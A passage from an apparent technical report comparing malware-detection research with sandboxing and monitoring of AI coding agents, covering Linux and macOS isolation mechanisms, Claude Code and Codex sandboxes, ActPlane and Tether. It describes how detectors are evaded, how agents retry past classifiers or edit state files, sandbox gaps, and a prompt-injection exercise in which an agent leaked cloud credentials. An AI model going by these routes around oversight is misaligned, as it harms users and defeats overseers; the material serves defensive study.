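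All of this concerns checks that must be right about every program. It is easier to build a check that may refuse whatever it can't analyze. Let $S$ be the set of programs that never infect anything, and let $A$ be the set that the check allows. Cohen's theorem rules out a computable check with $A = S$, but not one with $A \subset S$, where every allowed program is harmless. A simple check of this kind allows a short list of operations whose effects somebody has worked out in advance and refuses everything else, including any program on which the analysis runs out of time. It refuses Cohen's program $C$, which then infects nothing, so the only error is one false alarm.

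There must be infinitely many such false alarms. If $A$ left out only finitely many harmless programs, we could add them to the list by name and have a perfect check, which is impossible. But nearly all the false alarms could be for programs that nobody would ever write, so we can't infer from the theorem how often a cautious check would interfere with real work.

The impossibility result also doesn't apply to a control that makes infection impossible without predicting what a program will do. Evans uses a throwaway file system only as a step in a proof, but it would protect the real files from every program, virus or not. Copy-on-write staging for agents uses the same idea. Cohen concluded in 1987 that isolation was the only provably safe policy, but conceded that it is unacceptable for people who want to benefit from each other's work.

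Everyone else has to rely on imperfect detection. Cohen observed that any particular virus can be detected by some scheme, but no scheme can detect every virus, so experiments are needed to find out how well a detector works in practice.

### Static analysis against an author who adapts

In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) automatically rewrote three worms (programs that spread from machine to machine) to make them harder to analyse without changing their behaviour. Four commercial scanners had recognised all three originals. After the rewriting, two of the scanners missed all three worms and the other two missed one each. The four remaining detections, out of the original twelve, depended at least partly on bytes in the worms' stored data, which an attacker can also change.

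Signature scanners are easy to evade, so the researchers also tested a more advanced tool. It used model checking, which searches the possible paths through a program for a specified pattern, in this case looking up the program's own file name and then copying that file somewhere else. Because the pattern describes what a worm does, renaming or reordering parts of the code does not affect the match. The tool found all three original worms but none of the rewritten ones. Without the values that the programs computed only while running, it could not determine which library functions the code called or whether two calls involved the same file. The Steam updater's empty variable was an accidental gap of this kind.

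Moser and colleagues proved that recovering the hidden values exactly is NP-hard for one version of the rewriting, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The proof covers only the worst case, so good heuristics might still recover many of the values.

The rewriting had few drawbacks for the attacker. All 93 programs in a standard Linux package still passed the package's 210 tests afterwards, and programs that make heavy use of the processor took about 50% longer to run. Treating any sign of obfuscation as suspicious would also flag software that legitimate companies obfuscate to protect it from copying. Moser and colleagues favoured dynamic analysis because most of these obfuscations stop working once the code runs.

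### Classifiers that learn the wrapping

The objection about legitimate obfuscation turned out to matter a lot. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a routine that restores it at start-up. In *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues found that 75% of the malware in a security vendor's data was packed, but so was up to half of the harmless software. They assembled 392,168 programs and packed most of them themselves, so that they would know which packer had been used on each. They then trained classifiers on the programs' static features.

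A classifier trained on packed malware and unpacked harmless programs raised many false alarms on packed harmless programs. In another test, the researchers packed the harmless training programs with one group of packers and the malicious ones with another. The classifier then classified new programs by their packer, regardless of their contents.

The classifier did much better with a balanced training set. Packers leave some traces of the original file, which helped to separate malicious from harmless programs even though they need not have anything to do with behaviour. The improvement did not carry over to unfamiliar packers. When the researchers left one packer out of the training data and then tested on it, the false-positive rate was 44%, 47% and 83% for three of the packers. A classifier trained on all the laboratory packers missed 42% of the packed malware from the vendor's collection.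 When the researchers encrypted whole programs with their own packer, the classifier could not distinguish malicious from harmless programs at all, because the file contained no usable trace of what it would do.

Commercial products had the same weakness. The researchers packed 613 programs from a fresh copy of Windows 10 with a commercial packer and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus engines. For 564 of them (92%), more than ten engines reported malware.

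A model that judges shell commands could learn the same habit if the attacks in its tests are mostly encoded or otherwise odd-looking. This may partly explain why Anthropic's classifier missed a smaller share of the synthetic leaks than of the real overeager actions, though the published figures aren't enough to tell.

### Static and dynamic features compared

If running code exposes what disguises hide, dynamic features should detect malware better than static ones. Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, using 67,000 malicious programs (100 from each of 670 families of related malware) and 16,611 harmless ones. They extracted static features from every file and ran each program in a sandbox for up to five minutes. In the results below, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, recall is the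 share of malware found, and F1 combines the two.

| Features | Precision | Recall | F1 | Families told apart from harmless software without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.956 | 0.957 | 0.957 | 242 of 670 |
| Dynamic | 0.945 | 0.892 | 0.926 | 465 of 670 |
| Both | 0.963 | 0.934 | 0.948 | 450 of 670 |

Static features performed better overall. The dynamic classifier was perfect on nearly twice as many families, but on at least ten others it detected nothing. Its main problem was missing behaviour. In more than half of the families, an average of 77% of the samples lacked some of the file, registry, service or process activity that the classifier relied on. A sample may have detected the sandbox and suppressed its usual activity, or its command server may have gone offline. The researchers had already discarded samples that did nothing, so the dynamic score is probably slightly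 too high. Adding dynamic features to static ones made the F1 score slightly worse, so more information does not necessarily improve a check.

This doesn't refute Moser and colleagues, since nobody had adapted the malware to these classifiers. Dambra and colleagues also found no correlation between packing and accuracy, but about a fifth of their malware used well-known packers that were also in the training data. Aghakhani and colleagues had also found low error rates under that condition. Kaya and colleagues add that the sample was easy, because the harmless programs came from a trusted repository and at least 20 antivirus engines already recognised 93% of the malware. Static features seem to be better for malware that resembles known malware, but the experiment doesn't show whether they are also better for other malware.

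### Imitating normal behaviour

One family of behavioural detectors, inspired by the immune system, learns what a program normally does and raises an alarm at anything unfamiliar. A system called pH stored the runs of six consecutive system calls that a program made in ordinary use. Later it counted unfamiliar runs and slowed the program down as the count rose.

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained pH on a file server during two days of downloads and confirmed that it detected a published attack on that server. They then asked whether an attacker could do harm using only familiar runs. Let $A$ now stand for the set of call sequences that the detector accepts and $M$ for the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. An undetectable attack exists exactly when

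$$A \cap M \neq \emptyset$$

For a detector that remembers only the last few calls, a computer can answer this question quickly, and each of the researchers' searches took less than a second. The first search found no version of the published attack that pH would miss, because the attack needed calls that the server never made in normal use. Wagner and Soto then chose a slightly different goal that would be about as damaging, and the search found a sequence that achieved it without any run of calls unfamiliar to pH.

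pH recorded the names of the calls but not their arguments or results. Opening a shared library to read it and opening the password file to change it both counted as `open`. Wagner and Soto advised designers to include arguments and error codes and to keep the profile of normal behaviour as narrow as possible. Later detectors did model the arguments, which makes imitation harder. The experiment itself was small. It covered one attack, one server program and one detector, and the researchers checked the new sequence against the learned profile without carrying out the attack on a protected machine.

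Harmful histories that pass the check should be much easier to find among a coding agent's histories than among a file server's. A file server repeats a few operations, whereas an agent routinely installs packages, deletes directories and contacts new servers, so $A$ is very large for an agent. A profile of one task, such as clearing a cache, could be far narrower than a profile of everything the agent does.

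### Behaviour that changes under observation

Some malware looks for signs that it is in an analysis sandbox and, if it finds them, stops or does something innocent. Dambra and colleagues and Kaya and colleagues both cite earlier studies which estimated that 40% to 80% of malware has at least one evasive technique. To counter this, Dambra and colleagues filled their sandbox with popular applications and ordinary-looking files and used a tool that counters common evasive checks, but much of the behaviour was still missing.

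Kaya and colleagues measured what this does to a detector that leaves the laboratory. Their data included about a million traces of programs running on customers' Windows machines in more than 100 countries in early 2018. An antivirus vendor had recorded them because its earlier stages could not decide whether the programs were safe. About 900 of the programs turned out to be malware, and 25,000 were harmless. For comparison, the researchers collected traces of some 150,000 programs from two commercial sandboxes. They tested three published types of detector and set each to a false-positive rate of 1%. The best results were:

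| Training traces | Test traces | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Users' machines | about 17% |
| Users' machines | Users' machines | about 49% |

The test set from users' machines held roughly 400 malicious and 8,100 harmless programs. At a detection rate of 17%, there would be about 68 correct alarms and 81 false ones. On most computers, far fewer than one program in twenty is malicious, so in daily use the false alarms would outnumber the correct ones by a wider margin.

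A large part of the drop occurs because the samples are harder, since the product's earlier stages had already removed the easy ones. When Kaya and colleagues changed the mix of malware families in the sandbox test to match that on users' machines, detection fell from 93% to 63% even though the environment stayed the same.

The rest seems to come from differences between sandboxes and computers in everyday use. A certain Spotify file appeared only in malware traces in one sandbox, apparently because of the applications installed there, but only in traces of harmless programs on users' machines. The detectors had also learned to treat a very short trace as a sign of malware, since evasive malware tends to quit early in a sandbox. This clue is useless on a victim's machine, where the malware has no sandbox to evade.

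The behavior of harmless programs also varied. The launcher for the game platform Roblox either downloads game files or starts the game, depending on what the user clicks. In one sandbox it wrote a log file and stopped, probably because it had no internet connection. In the other it downloaded files. It did not start the game in either sandbox.

The researchers tried several remedies, including training the detector to give consistent answers for the same program in different environments. These raised the two lower figures in the table to 22% and 52%. The data are old and come from one vendor's customers. The researchers also used the test results to pick their best models, which should inflate the detection figures. But detection was still rising as they added training data from users' machines, so a vendor with a larger collection could probably do better than 49%.

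A trial run of `cleanup.py` could mislead in the same way, even if nobody tried to evade detection. A fresh container would have no datasets next to the cache and no storage key in the log. The script would delete some old cache files and post a harmless summary, and the trace would look fine. The trial is informative only if the container reproduces the parts of the real machine that the harm depends on, and the tester may not know beforehand which parts those are.

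### Ransomware and detection by effect

The detectors that Kaya and colleagues tested use a program's complete trace, so they can classify the program only after it finishes. The researchers note that catching ransomware before it encrypts personal files is harder because the detector would have less information, so they regard their detection rates as an upper bound for that task.

Ransomware encrypts its victim's files and demands payment for the key. Its code can take any form, and its system calls can resemble those of a backup program, but it has to replace readable documents with data that looks random. A monitor that detects ransomware by this effect can compare a file before and after a change and test whether it still has the format its name implies, whether any of the old content survives, and whether the new content looks random. CryptoDrop and ShieldFS, two research systems from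 2016, take this general approach.

One such change is weak evidence of an attack, because people also compress folders and encrypt documents on purpose. Cohen described a benign virus that asks the user's permission and then compresses other programs to save space. The monitor therefore has to wait for several suspicious changes. If it raises the alarm at the $k$-th changed file, the user has already lost up to $k$ files, unless something has kept copies. A smaller $k$ saves more files but interrupts more legitimate backups. ShieldFS keeps copies of files as programs change them, so that it can restore the originals.

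An attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. Cohen discussed this for virus detectors in 1984 but thought thresholds could still be useful, because an attacker who has to keep dangerous requests rare also has to spread more slowly. For ransomware, the extra time gives the victim a chance to notice the attack.

Counting effects suits neither half of the cleanup accident. The developer had asked for a mass deletion, so a limit on deleted files would also raise the alarm on a correct run. The leak was one message, and the harm is complete once the storage key is in the chat channel, so even $k = 1$ comes too late. Counting works best when the damage builds up over many similar steps and somebody can undo the early ones.

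### How far the analogy holds for agents

A malware author wants to get past the detector and can test new versions until one does, whereas an overeager or mistaken agent isn't trying to evade detection. *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment* (Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar, 2008) shows how much this difference can matter for taint tracking, which marks data from an untrusted source and follows it through a program. The method is quite robust at detecting attacks on benign software but has many difficulties when the software itself may be hostile. Static analysis of agents' scripts probably also works better when the script isn't written to evade it. If so, the results on obfuscation and imitation are too pessimistic for ordinary accidents, but they are a fair warning about a misaligned model or an agent following planted instructions.

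In another respect, malware is the easier case. A piece of ransomware is malicious on every computer it reaches, so a vendor who has identified it once can protect all customers with one signature. Some programs are borderline, such as Evans's example of software that replaces the advertisements in web pages, which may be malware or may be an ad blocker that the owner wants. With agents, whether an action is harmful normally depends on what the user wants, so a verdict on one user's deletion helps little in judging the next user's.

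Agents also constantly write new scripts, which a blocklist of known files would hardly ever match. A check on agents would therefore have to judge programs that nobody has been able to classify in advance, roughly as Kaya and colleagues' detectors did. Their figures from users' machines are a better warning of how poorly such a check might perform than the 95% from the laboratory.

The antivirus industry has plenty of examples to train detectors on. Dambra and colleagues cite counts of more than 400,000 new malicious programs a day in 2022. Anthropic's test set has only 52 real overeager actions, too few to train a behavioural detector. A detector trained on synthetic attacks may learn the habits of whoever generated them, much as malware detectors trained on sandbox traces learned patterns involving Spotify.

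The biggest advantage of checking agents over detecting malware is that refusal causes little disruption. People install new software constantly, so home users would soon uninstall an antivirus product that blocked everything unfamiliar. A harness can refuse a command it cannot analyse and let the agent rewrite it in a plainer form, as auto mode already does with some deletions. No static check could classify the fully encrypted programs of Aghakhani and colleagues, but a harness can refuse to run such programs because hardly any agent task requires one.

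When a check refuses an action, the agent tries again, and each attempt is another chance to get past the check. Suppose a check misses 5% of the harmful ways to do something, and an agent determined to do it keeps producing new ones. If the misses were independent, at least one of ten attempts would get past the check with probability $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Returning to the user after three blocks in a row, as auto mode does, would reduce this to about 14%. An honest agent looking for another route can also find one that the check does not cover, as happened when Ji and colleagues' agent edited state files directly.

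## Restricting processes by system call and file access

An operating system can limit what a process does without anyone having to judge its code. If the kernel refuses every write under a directory, a script cannot delete the files there, whether the script is malicious, obfuscated or mistaken. The hard part is writing the policy, because somebody has to decide in advance which files and system calls a task needs.

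For the cleanup task, suppose the project is in `/home/dev/app`, with the cache in `build/cache`, the datasets in `build/datasets` and the log in `build.log`. A reasonable policy would let the script read the project and the system's software, but not the developer's SSH keys. The script could write and delete only in `build/cache` and connect only to the chat service. Developers usually enforce such a policy with a combination of the following mechanisms.

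| Mechanism | What the kernel compares | When it decides | What child processes inherit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount namespace (Linux) | Where a path leads in the process's own arrangement of directories, and whether that place is writable | At each file operation, using an arrangement made at launch | The same arrangement |
| Landlock (Linux) | The file's place in the directory tree and the kind of operation, against a list of granted rights | When the process opens, creates, moves or deletes a file | All the rules; a child can tighten them but not loosen them |
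| Seccomp filter (Linux) | The number of the system call and the plain numbers passed with it | Before the kernel starts on the call | All the filters; a child can add more but not remove any |
| Seatbelt (macOS) | The kind of operation and the resolved path, against a profile | At each operation | The profile |
| eBPF program (Linux) | Whatever its author has programmed | When an event reaches the program's hook | Nothing automatically; the program must keep track of the agent's descendants |

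### Namespaces and bubblewrap

A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of a system resource, such as the directory tree, the list of running processes or the network interfaces. Bubblewrap is a small Linux program that creates namespaces, arranges the directories inside them and starts a command there. It needs no administrator rights, although recent versions of Ubuntu block the kind of namespace it uses until an administrator makes an exception. For the cleanup script, the call could look like this:

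```
bwrap --ro-bind / / --dev /dev --proc /proc \
      --tmpfs /home/dev/.ssh \
      --bind /home/dev/app/build/cache /home/dev/app/build/cache \
      --unshare-pid --unshare-net \
      python cleanup.py
```

The option `--ro-bind / /` makes the whole disk visible but read-only. An empty directory mounted over the SSH keys hides them, and a writable mount lets the script update the cache. With `--unshare-net`, the script is cut off from the machine's network, so it needs a relay to a proxy outside the sandbox to post to the chat service.

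Rules about directories often overlap. *linux sandbox*, a README file for OpenAI's Codex, explains that the narrower path takes precedence. In the cleanup case, a developer could therefore make the project writable, `build` read-only and `build/cache` writable again. In Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which Claude Code's sandbox builds on, a denied write always overrides an allowed one, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*. The developer would therefore have to deny writes to `build/datasets` by name, and would need to know that it was at risk.

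### Landlock file rules

With Landlock, an ordinary process can permanently give up rights it does not need. It lists the directories where certain operations should remain allowed, and the kernel refuses those operations everywhere else. At each attempt, the kernel first finds the file, then searches from there up through the parent directories for a rule that grants the operation. Files that were open before the rules took effect stay usable, so a launcher has to apply the rules before it starts the untrusted command.

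Landlock has separate rights for writing to a file and deleting it. A policy could let the script append to `build.log` but not delete it, whereas a writable mount normally permits both.

Later versions of Landlock added restrictions on TCP ports, and then on signals and some local connections between processes. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a sandbox for agents' commands that relies on all of these, so it will not start on kernels older than Linux 6.12. A sandbox that starts anyway and silently enforces fewer restrictions is worse in one respect, because the developer may rely on protection that is missing.

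### Seccomp filters

A program makes a system call by passing the kernel a number that identifies the call and up to six numeric arguments. A seccomp filter is a short program that receives these numbers and determines whether the call proceeds, fails with an error or ends the process. One argument to `socket` specifies whether the socket is for internet or local connections, so a filter can refuse internet sockets and allow the rest. Codex uses such a filter to block network access. It also sets a flag called `no_new_privs`, which stops the process and its children from gaining privileges by launching a program such as `sudo`.

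The numbers are much less informative for a file operation. The call `unlinkat` passes the memory address of a path, and the filter cannot read the path at that address. The filter could block every `unlinkat` call, which would protect the datasets but also prevent the cleanup.

### The gap between check and use

A filter that could read the path would still be unsafe, because the path can change after the check. Once the filter approves the call, the kernel reads the path again from the same memory. In the meantime, another thread, or another process that shares the memory, may have replaced it with a different path. Even if the text stays the same, a symbolic link along the path may lead somewhere else by the time the kernel follows it.

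Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) lists such races among the recurring problems of security tools that intercept system calls. Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007) shows that attackers could exploit the races in practice in several such tools.

The usual remedy is to check access later, at security hooks in the kernel that run after the kernel has copied the path and found the file. A rule at such a hook applies to the same file object that the kernel is about to open or delete, so $p_1$ and $p_2$ cannot differ. Landlock works this way, so a sandbox can safely use Landlock to restrict paths and seccomp to restrict whole classes of calls.

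Some decisions suit neither mechanism, such as whether a connection goes to an approved host. Sandlock handles these with a mode of seccomp that suspends the call and passes it to a supervisor, a separate process that the agent's command cannot alter. For a connection, the supervisor copies the destination once, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. The supervisor cannot launch a program for the command this way, because the kernel has to do that and will read the arguments from memory again. Sandlock therefore pauses every thread and process that could change that memory before it reads the arguments. If it cannot pause them all, it refuses the launch.

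Wang and Zheng treat the name of a launched program as a signal, not a security boundary, because hostile code can rename a tool or reimplement it. The name is still useful for detecting when a task moves to a new phase. For example, installing packages needs the network, but the tests that follow often don't, so a developer can have Sandlock withdraw network access when the test runner starts.

Agents run many short commands, so start-up time matters. On a laptop-class machine, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds per command, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run a trivial command. Sandlock gave the intended result in all ten checks of permitted and forbidden operations. These checks confirm that the rules work as written, but they did not include attempts to get around the rules.

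### Seatbelt on macOS

Seatbelt, the sandbox framework built into macOS, uses one profile to control access to files, network connections and communication between programs. *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex generates a profile that denies everything by default, then allows writes to certain directories, except for read-only paths inside them.

Seatbelt compares the resolved path, so a rule for `/tmp` must name `/private/tmp`, where `/tmp` points on a Mac. The timing of the decision also affects which files are protected. Anthropic's sandbox runtime forbids writes to Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. On macOS the rule applies when a write happens, so it covers a repository that the agent creates during a session. On Linux the runtime lists the protected paths at launch, so the list leaves out the new repository.

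### eBPF hooks

Administrators can also load their own small programs into the Linux kernel through eBPF. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the kernel analyses the program and rejects it unless it can establish, for example, that the program finishes and reads only valid memory. The administrator then attaches the program to a hook, such as the start of a process or the opening of a file. A program on a security hook can refuse the operation, but one on a tracepoint, which only reports events, can at most record the operation or kill the process afterwards. Loading either kind normally requires administrator rights, but using the other Linux mechanisms does not.

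eBPF programs can keep state between events, and this makes them useful for agents. Agent-Warden marks the agent's process and passes the mark on by a few rules. A child process inherits it, a marked process marks any file it writes, and a process that reads a marked file becomes marked as well. When a child exits, its parent takes over the mark. In a test, this reconstructed a chain in which one process wrote a file and an unrelated process later read it, which was missing from the agent's own log. Agent-Warden only observes and does not block, and it added 0.2% to 3.5% to running time. The marks also overstate the connection, because a process may read a marked file without using anything from it.

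### The cleanup script under the policy

With the `bwrap` call above, `cleanup.py` starts normally and reads the wrong path from its settings file. It deletes old files in `build/cache`. When it reaches `build/datasets`, the kernel refuses the first deletion with the error "Read-only file system". The datasets survive even though no check examined the script.

Most Python scripts would stop at that error, leaving the cache half cleared and the summary unposted, so the storage key would stay private by luck. A script that skips files it cannot delete would continue to the end and post the last lines of the log. The key would then leak, because the policy permits both reading the log and connecting to the chat service.

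The agent then has to interpret the error. "Read-only file system" is accurate, but the agent can't tell from it that the developer wanted the datasets kept. An overeager agent may mistake the error for a technical fault and look for a way around it.

### The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code has a sandbox for shell commands, which uses bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Anthropic leaves it off by default. When it is on, commands and all their child processes can write to the working directory and a temporary directory, and can reach only approved hosts. They can read almost the whole disk, including files with passwords and keys, unless the user forbids it.

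These defaults would not have saved the datasets, which are inside the working directory. They protect the rest of the machine from the project's commands, but most of the files an agent could damage by mistake are probably in the project.

Some files in the working directory are still read-only, including Claude Code's own settings, shell start-up files and Git hooks. A command that could edit them could give itself new permissions or plant code that runs later outside the sandbox. Keeping these files read-only applies Anderson's requirement that a check be tamper-proof.

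Several parts of Claude Code run outside this sandbox:

- The built-in tools for reading, editing and fetching follow the permission rules instead. A sandbox rule against reading a file does not stop the Read tool.
- Local tool servers (separate programs that offer the agent further tools) and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points) have the user's full access.
- Users can exempt commands that do not work in the sandbox, such as `docker`. If an exempt command takes its instructions from a file in the project, the agent can write that file and then have the command act on it with full access.
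- If the sandbox cannot start, for instance because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has chosen to have it exit instead.

A command that fails inside the sandbox may also be retried outside it. The agent requests the retry, and either the user or auto mode's classifier decides, depending on the mode. For the cleanup script, that decision would again be based on the text `python cleanup.py`, but if approved, the script would run without the sandbox. An allow rule that matches the command approves the retry without a prompt. Anthropic offers a strict mode that ignores these requests, and a team that relies on the sandbox for protection should turn it on.

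Anthropic considers the shell sandbox insufficient for unattended work and recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside either its sandbox runtime, a container or a virtual machine. The same boundary then applies to file tools, tool servers and hooks as well as shell commands.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the shell sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because commands inside it can run without approval. That is a large gain, since people quickly stop reading prompts, but it measures interruptions, not harmful actions. The article's better evidence for the value of a boundary is an internal exercise from February 2026, in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that asked it, among ordinary setup steps, to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A check that judges actions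 by the user's wishes had little reason to block this, because the user had apparently asked for it. Blocking access to the server or the credentials file would have prevented the leak whoever asked for it, though the shell sandbox leaves that file readable by default.

Codex applies its sandbox by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers, a sandbox that typically limits the agent to the current workspace with the network off, and an approval policy that sets when the agent must stop and ask. According to Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025), the Linux version combined Landlock with seccomp in late 2025. Bubblewrap has since become the main mechanism, with Landlock as a fallback for simpler policies. *linux sandbox* describes a disk that is read-only except for the workspace, where `.git` and Codex's own settings directory also stay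 read-only.

Users can also switch the Codex sandbox off, but OpenAI doesn't allow its own staff to do so. The configuration in *Running Codex safely* permits only the read-only and workspace-writing modes and requires approval for unfamiliar internet domains.

### Rules about sequences of events

The sandboxes described so far check each operation separately, but many of the rules that developers give their agents concern a sequence of operations. *ActPlane* examines the instruction files of 64 popular software projects, which contained 1,361 rules for agents. About 29% of the rules concerned a single event, such as a command or a file access. Another 16% depended on several events, like the common rule to run the tests before committing a change. Most of the remainder concerned the contents of files or the agent's style, which kernel events do not show.

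Many rules were also too vague to enforce as written. Of the rules that the system could observe in principle, only 26% named their commands and paths explicitly. The rest depended on the current task or used phrases such as "the test suite", whose meaning depends on the project.

ActPlane has a language model translate each rule into a small formal language and enforces the result with eBPF. For the cleanup task, a rule could be `block unlink "/home/dev/app/build/datasets/**" if AGENT`, followed by a reason that the agent receives when the kernel refuses a deletion. Besides `block`, a rule can use `kill`, which ends the process after the event, or `notify`, which only sends a message. To enforce rules about sequences, the kernel program keeps labels on processes, files and connections and passes them on much as Agent-Warden does. Rules loaded before the agent starts are binding. The agent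 can add stricter rules for itself and its subagents, but it cannot weaken those it has inherited.

The main experiment used 38 of the rules. For each rule, a model wrote two runs that complied and three that broke it, for 190 runs in total. One violation was a plain tool call, one took place inside a script, and one was hidden behind a command that looked harmless. The tested agent could then take up to five more steps. A run with a violation counted as correct only if the check responded and the agent then complied. A compliant run counted as correct if the check did not wrongly interfere.

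| Check | Violations put right (of 114) | Compliant runs disturbed (of 76) | Correct outcomes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judging each tool call | 44 | 28 | 48.4% |
| Pattern rules on tool calls | 38 | 28 | 45.3% |
| Tracking of data flow between tool calls | 41 | 24 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane with explanations | 86 | 18 | 75.8% |

ActPlane with explanations detected 77.2% of the violations, while the three checks on tool calls detected 34% to 40%. All the systems did about equally well on plain tool calls. The difference came from violations hidden inside a script, as with `cleanup.py`, on which the three tool-level checks scored close to zero.

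Explanations had little effect on detection, which was 75.4% without them, but they affected what the agent did next. It complied after 97.7% of detected violations when it received a reason, and after 31.4% when it did not. If the only goal is to prevent a forbidden operation, the detection rates therefore matter more than the gap between 53.7% and 75.8%. More runs were also disturbed with explanations (18) than without them (1). *ActPlane* attributes 17 of the 18 to rules that were too broad. The same rules probably did less damage without explanations because about two thirds of the clauses in the full collection of translated rules only send a notice, and a notice without text changes little.

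Replaying an agent's tool actions took 1.9% longer with 32 rules loaded. The largest slowdown was 8.4%, when compiling the Linux kernel with 100 rules loaded. No rule fired during these measurements.

The experiment favoured ActPlane in some ways. Two thirds of the violations used indirect routes, which may be far more than in ordinary work. One model wrote the runs, a second translated the rules, and a third judged the outcomes, although human reviewers agreed with every judgment they checked. Detection rose to 94.7% after the translator revised the rules once, but it used the runs that had escaped detection to revise them. The increase therefore shows that mistakes can be repaired, but not how well the rules would work on new cases. Rules that name a program also miss equivalent programs. A rule about `git commit` would not match a different Git client, though the client's writes and connections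 would still reach the kernel hooks.

### Tracking sensitive data through system calls

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) also keeps labels but first runs each command on a temporary copy of the file system. It records the command's system calls, infers what the command read, wrote and sent, and makes the changes permanent only if a policy allows all of them. A proxy holds back network requests until the policy check is complete.

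Each file $r$ has a label $\sigma(r)$, such as Public or Sensitive, and the agent's context has a label $\mathcal{T}$. The sign $\sqcup$ stands for the stricter of two labels. When the agent reads a file, and when it writes one from its context, the labels change as follows:

$$\text{read: } \mathcal{T} \leftarrow \mathcal{T} \sqcup \sigma(r) \qquad\qquad \text{write: } \sigma(r) \leftarrow \sigma(r) \sqcup \mathcal{T}$$

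In Tether, a copy of a file takes on the label of the original, so the policy can refuse to upload anything that is not labelled Public. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it and repeats the upload. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and refuses the second.

Tether could also stop the leak from `cleanup.py` if the developer had labelled the file holding the storage key as Sensitive and the build had run under Tether. The build process read that file before writing the log, so Tether would label the log Sensitive too and block the script from sending it to the chat service. It would also block a summary that left out the key, because it labels whole files rather than particular lines.

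Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two collections of software and administration tasks. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs in scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). An open-source version of Claude Code's auto mode, using Claude Sonnet 5, caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless ones. When the researchers gave it Tether's policy to read, it wrongly blocked only 3.5% of the harmless runs but caught 89.2% of the harmful ones. It did not detect attacks inside scripts in either setting.

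The perfect score excludes runs whose actions Tether cannot model, such as database queries and processes that continue in the background. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy by testing it on runs from the benchmarks, so error rates on unfamiliar tasks could be noticeably higher. In a separate exercise, a model instructed to defeat Tether succeeded in 40% of its attempts against an early version and in none after two rounds of repairs.

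Seventeen of the false alarms came from commands like a recursive text search, which opens every file under a directory. The system calls show that the search opened a secret file, but not whether anything from the file reached the agent, so Tether has to assume that something did.

### Permitted operations with harmful results

ActPlane's developers also tested it on 361 office and administration tasks designed to tempt an agent into causing harm. A model wrote each task's policy from the task description alone. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these (74%). It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it. In some of the 28 misses, the harm was in the wording of a chat message or the contents of a file that the agent was allowed to write. In others, the agent changed data inside another service, which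 a hook on file operations does not cover.

Sistla and colleagues found the same limit with Tether. If an agent is allowed to edit a source file, the kernel cannot distinguish a write that fixes a bug from one that adds a security hole. They judged that 28% of the runs in one collection and 22% in the other could be assessed only by a check that reads the content.

In a more everyday case, the agent in Ji and colleagues' stress test edited job state files in the project directory, where either product's default sandbox would have let a shell command change them. A stricter file rule would help only if other people's jobs were recorded in separate files. If all the jobs share one file, the kernel can allow or forbid the agent to write to that file, but it can't limit the agent to changing one job's record.

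## Restricting network traffic

The file rules for `cleanup.py` protected the datasets but not the storage key. A network policy can limit which services the script reaches. If the developer decrypts the traffic, the policy can also limit what the script sends to those services.

### One exit through a proxy

The usual procedure is to remove network access entirely and then add back one supervised exit. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends it for containers and virtual machines alike:

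1. Start the agent's environment without a network, for example with `--network none` in Docker or `--unshare-net` in bubblewrap. Direct connections to other hosts then fail.
2. Run a proxy, a program that forwards requests, outside that environment. Give the agent one channel to it, such as a Unix socket (a local connection that appears as a file).
3. Have the proxy refuse every destination that is not on a list, and list only the hosts the task needs.
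4. Keep passwords and tokens at the proxy, which adds them to requests on their way out.
5. Log the traffic there as well.

The first step, removing direct network access, mainly enforces the list of allowed hosts. Programs get the proxy's address from environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, but some ignore these variables, including the standard `fetch` function in Node.js by default. Such a program would bypass the list on a machine with an ordinary network, but its connection fails when direct access is removed. In Claude Code's sandbox, plain `ssh` and most database drivers fail this way even if their host is on the list. Users can exempt such a tool from the sandbox, but it then has no network limits.

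Some settings open the network further than a user might expect. According to OpenAI, switching on the network for commands in Codex gives them unrestricted access unless the separate proxy feature is also on. In Claude Code, a command that needs an unlisted host normally waits for the user's approval. In auto mode, the agent names the hosts with the command, the classifier reviews both together, and an approval covers only that command. But if the user has switched off permission prompts, commands can reach unlisted hosts unless a strict list is in force, according to Anthropic's documentation. A developer who turns off the prompts because they expect the sandbox to contain the agent may therefore also remove the sandbox's network restrictions.

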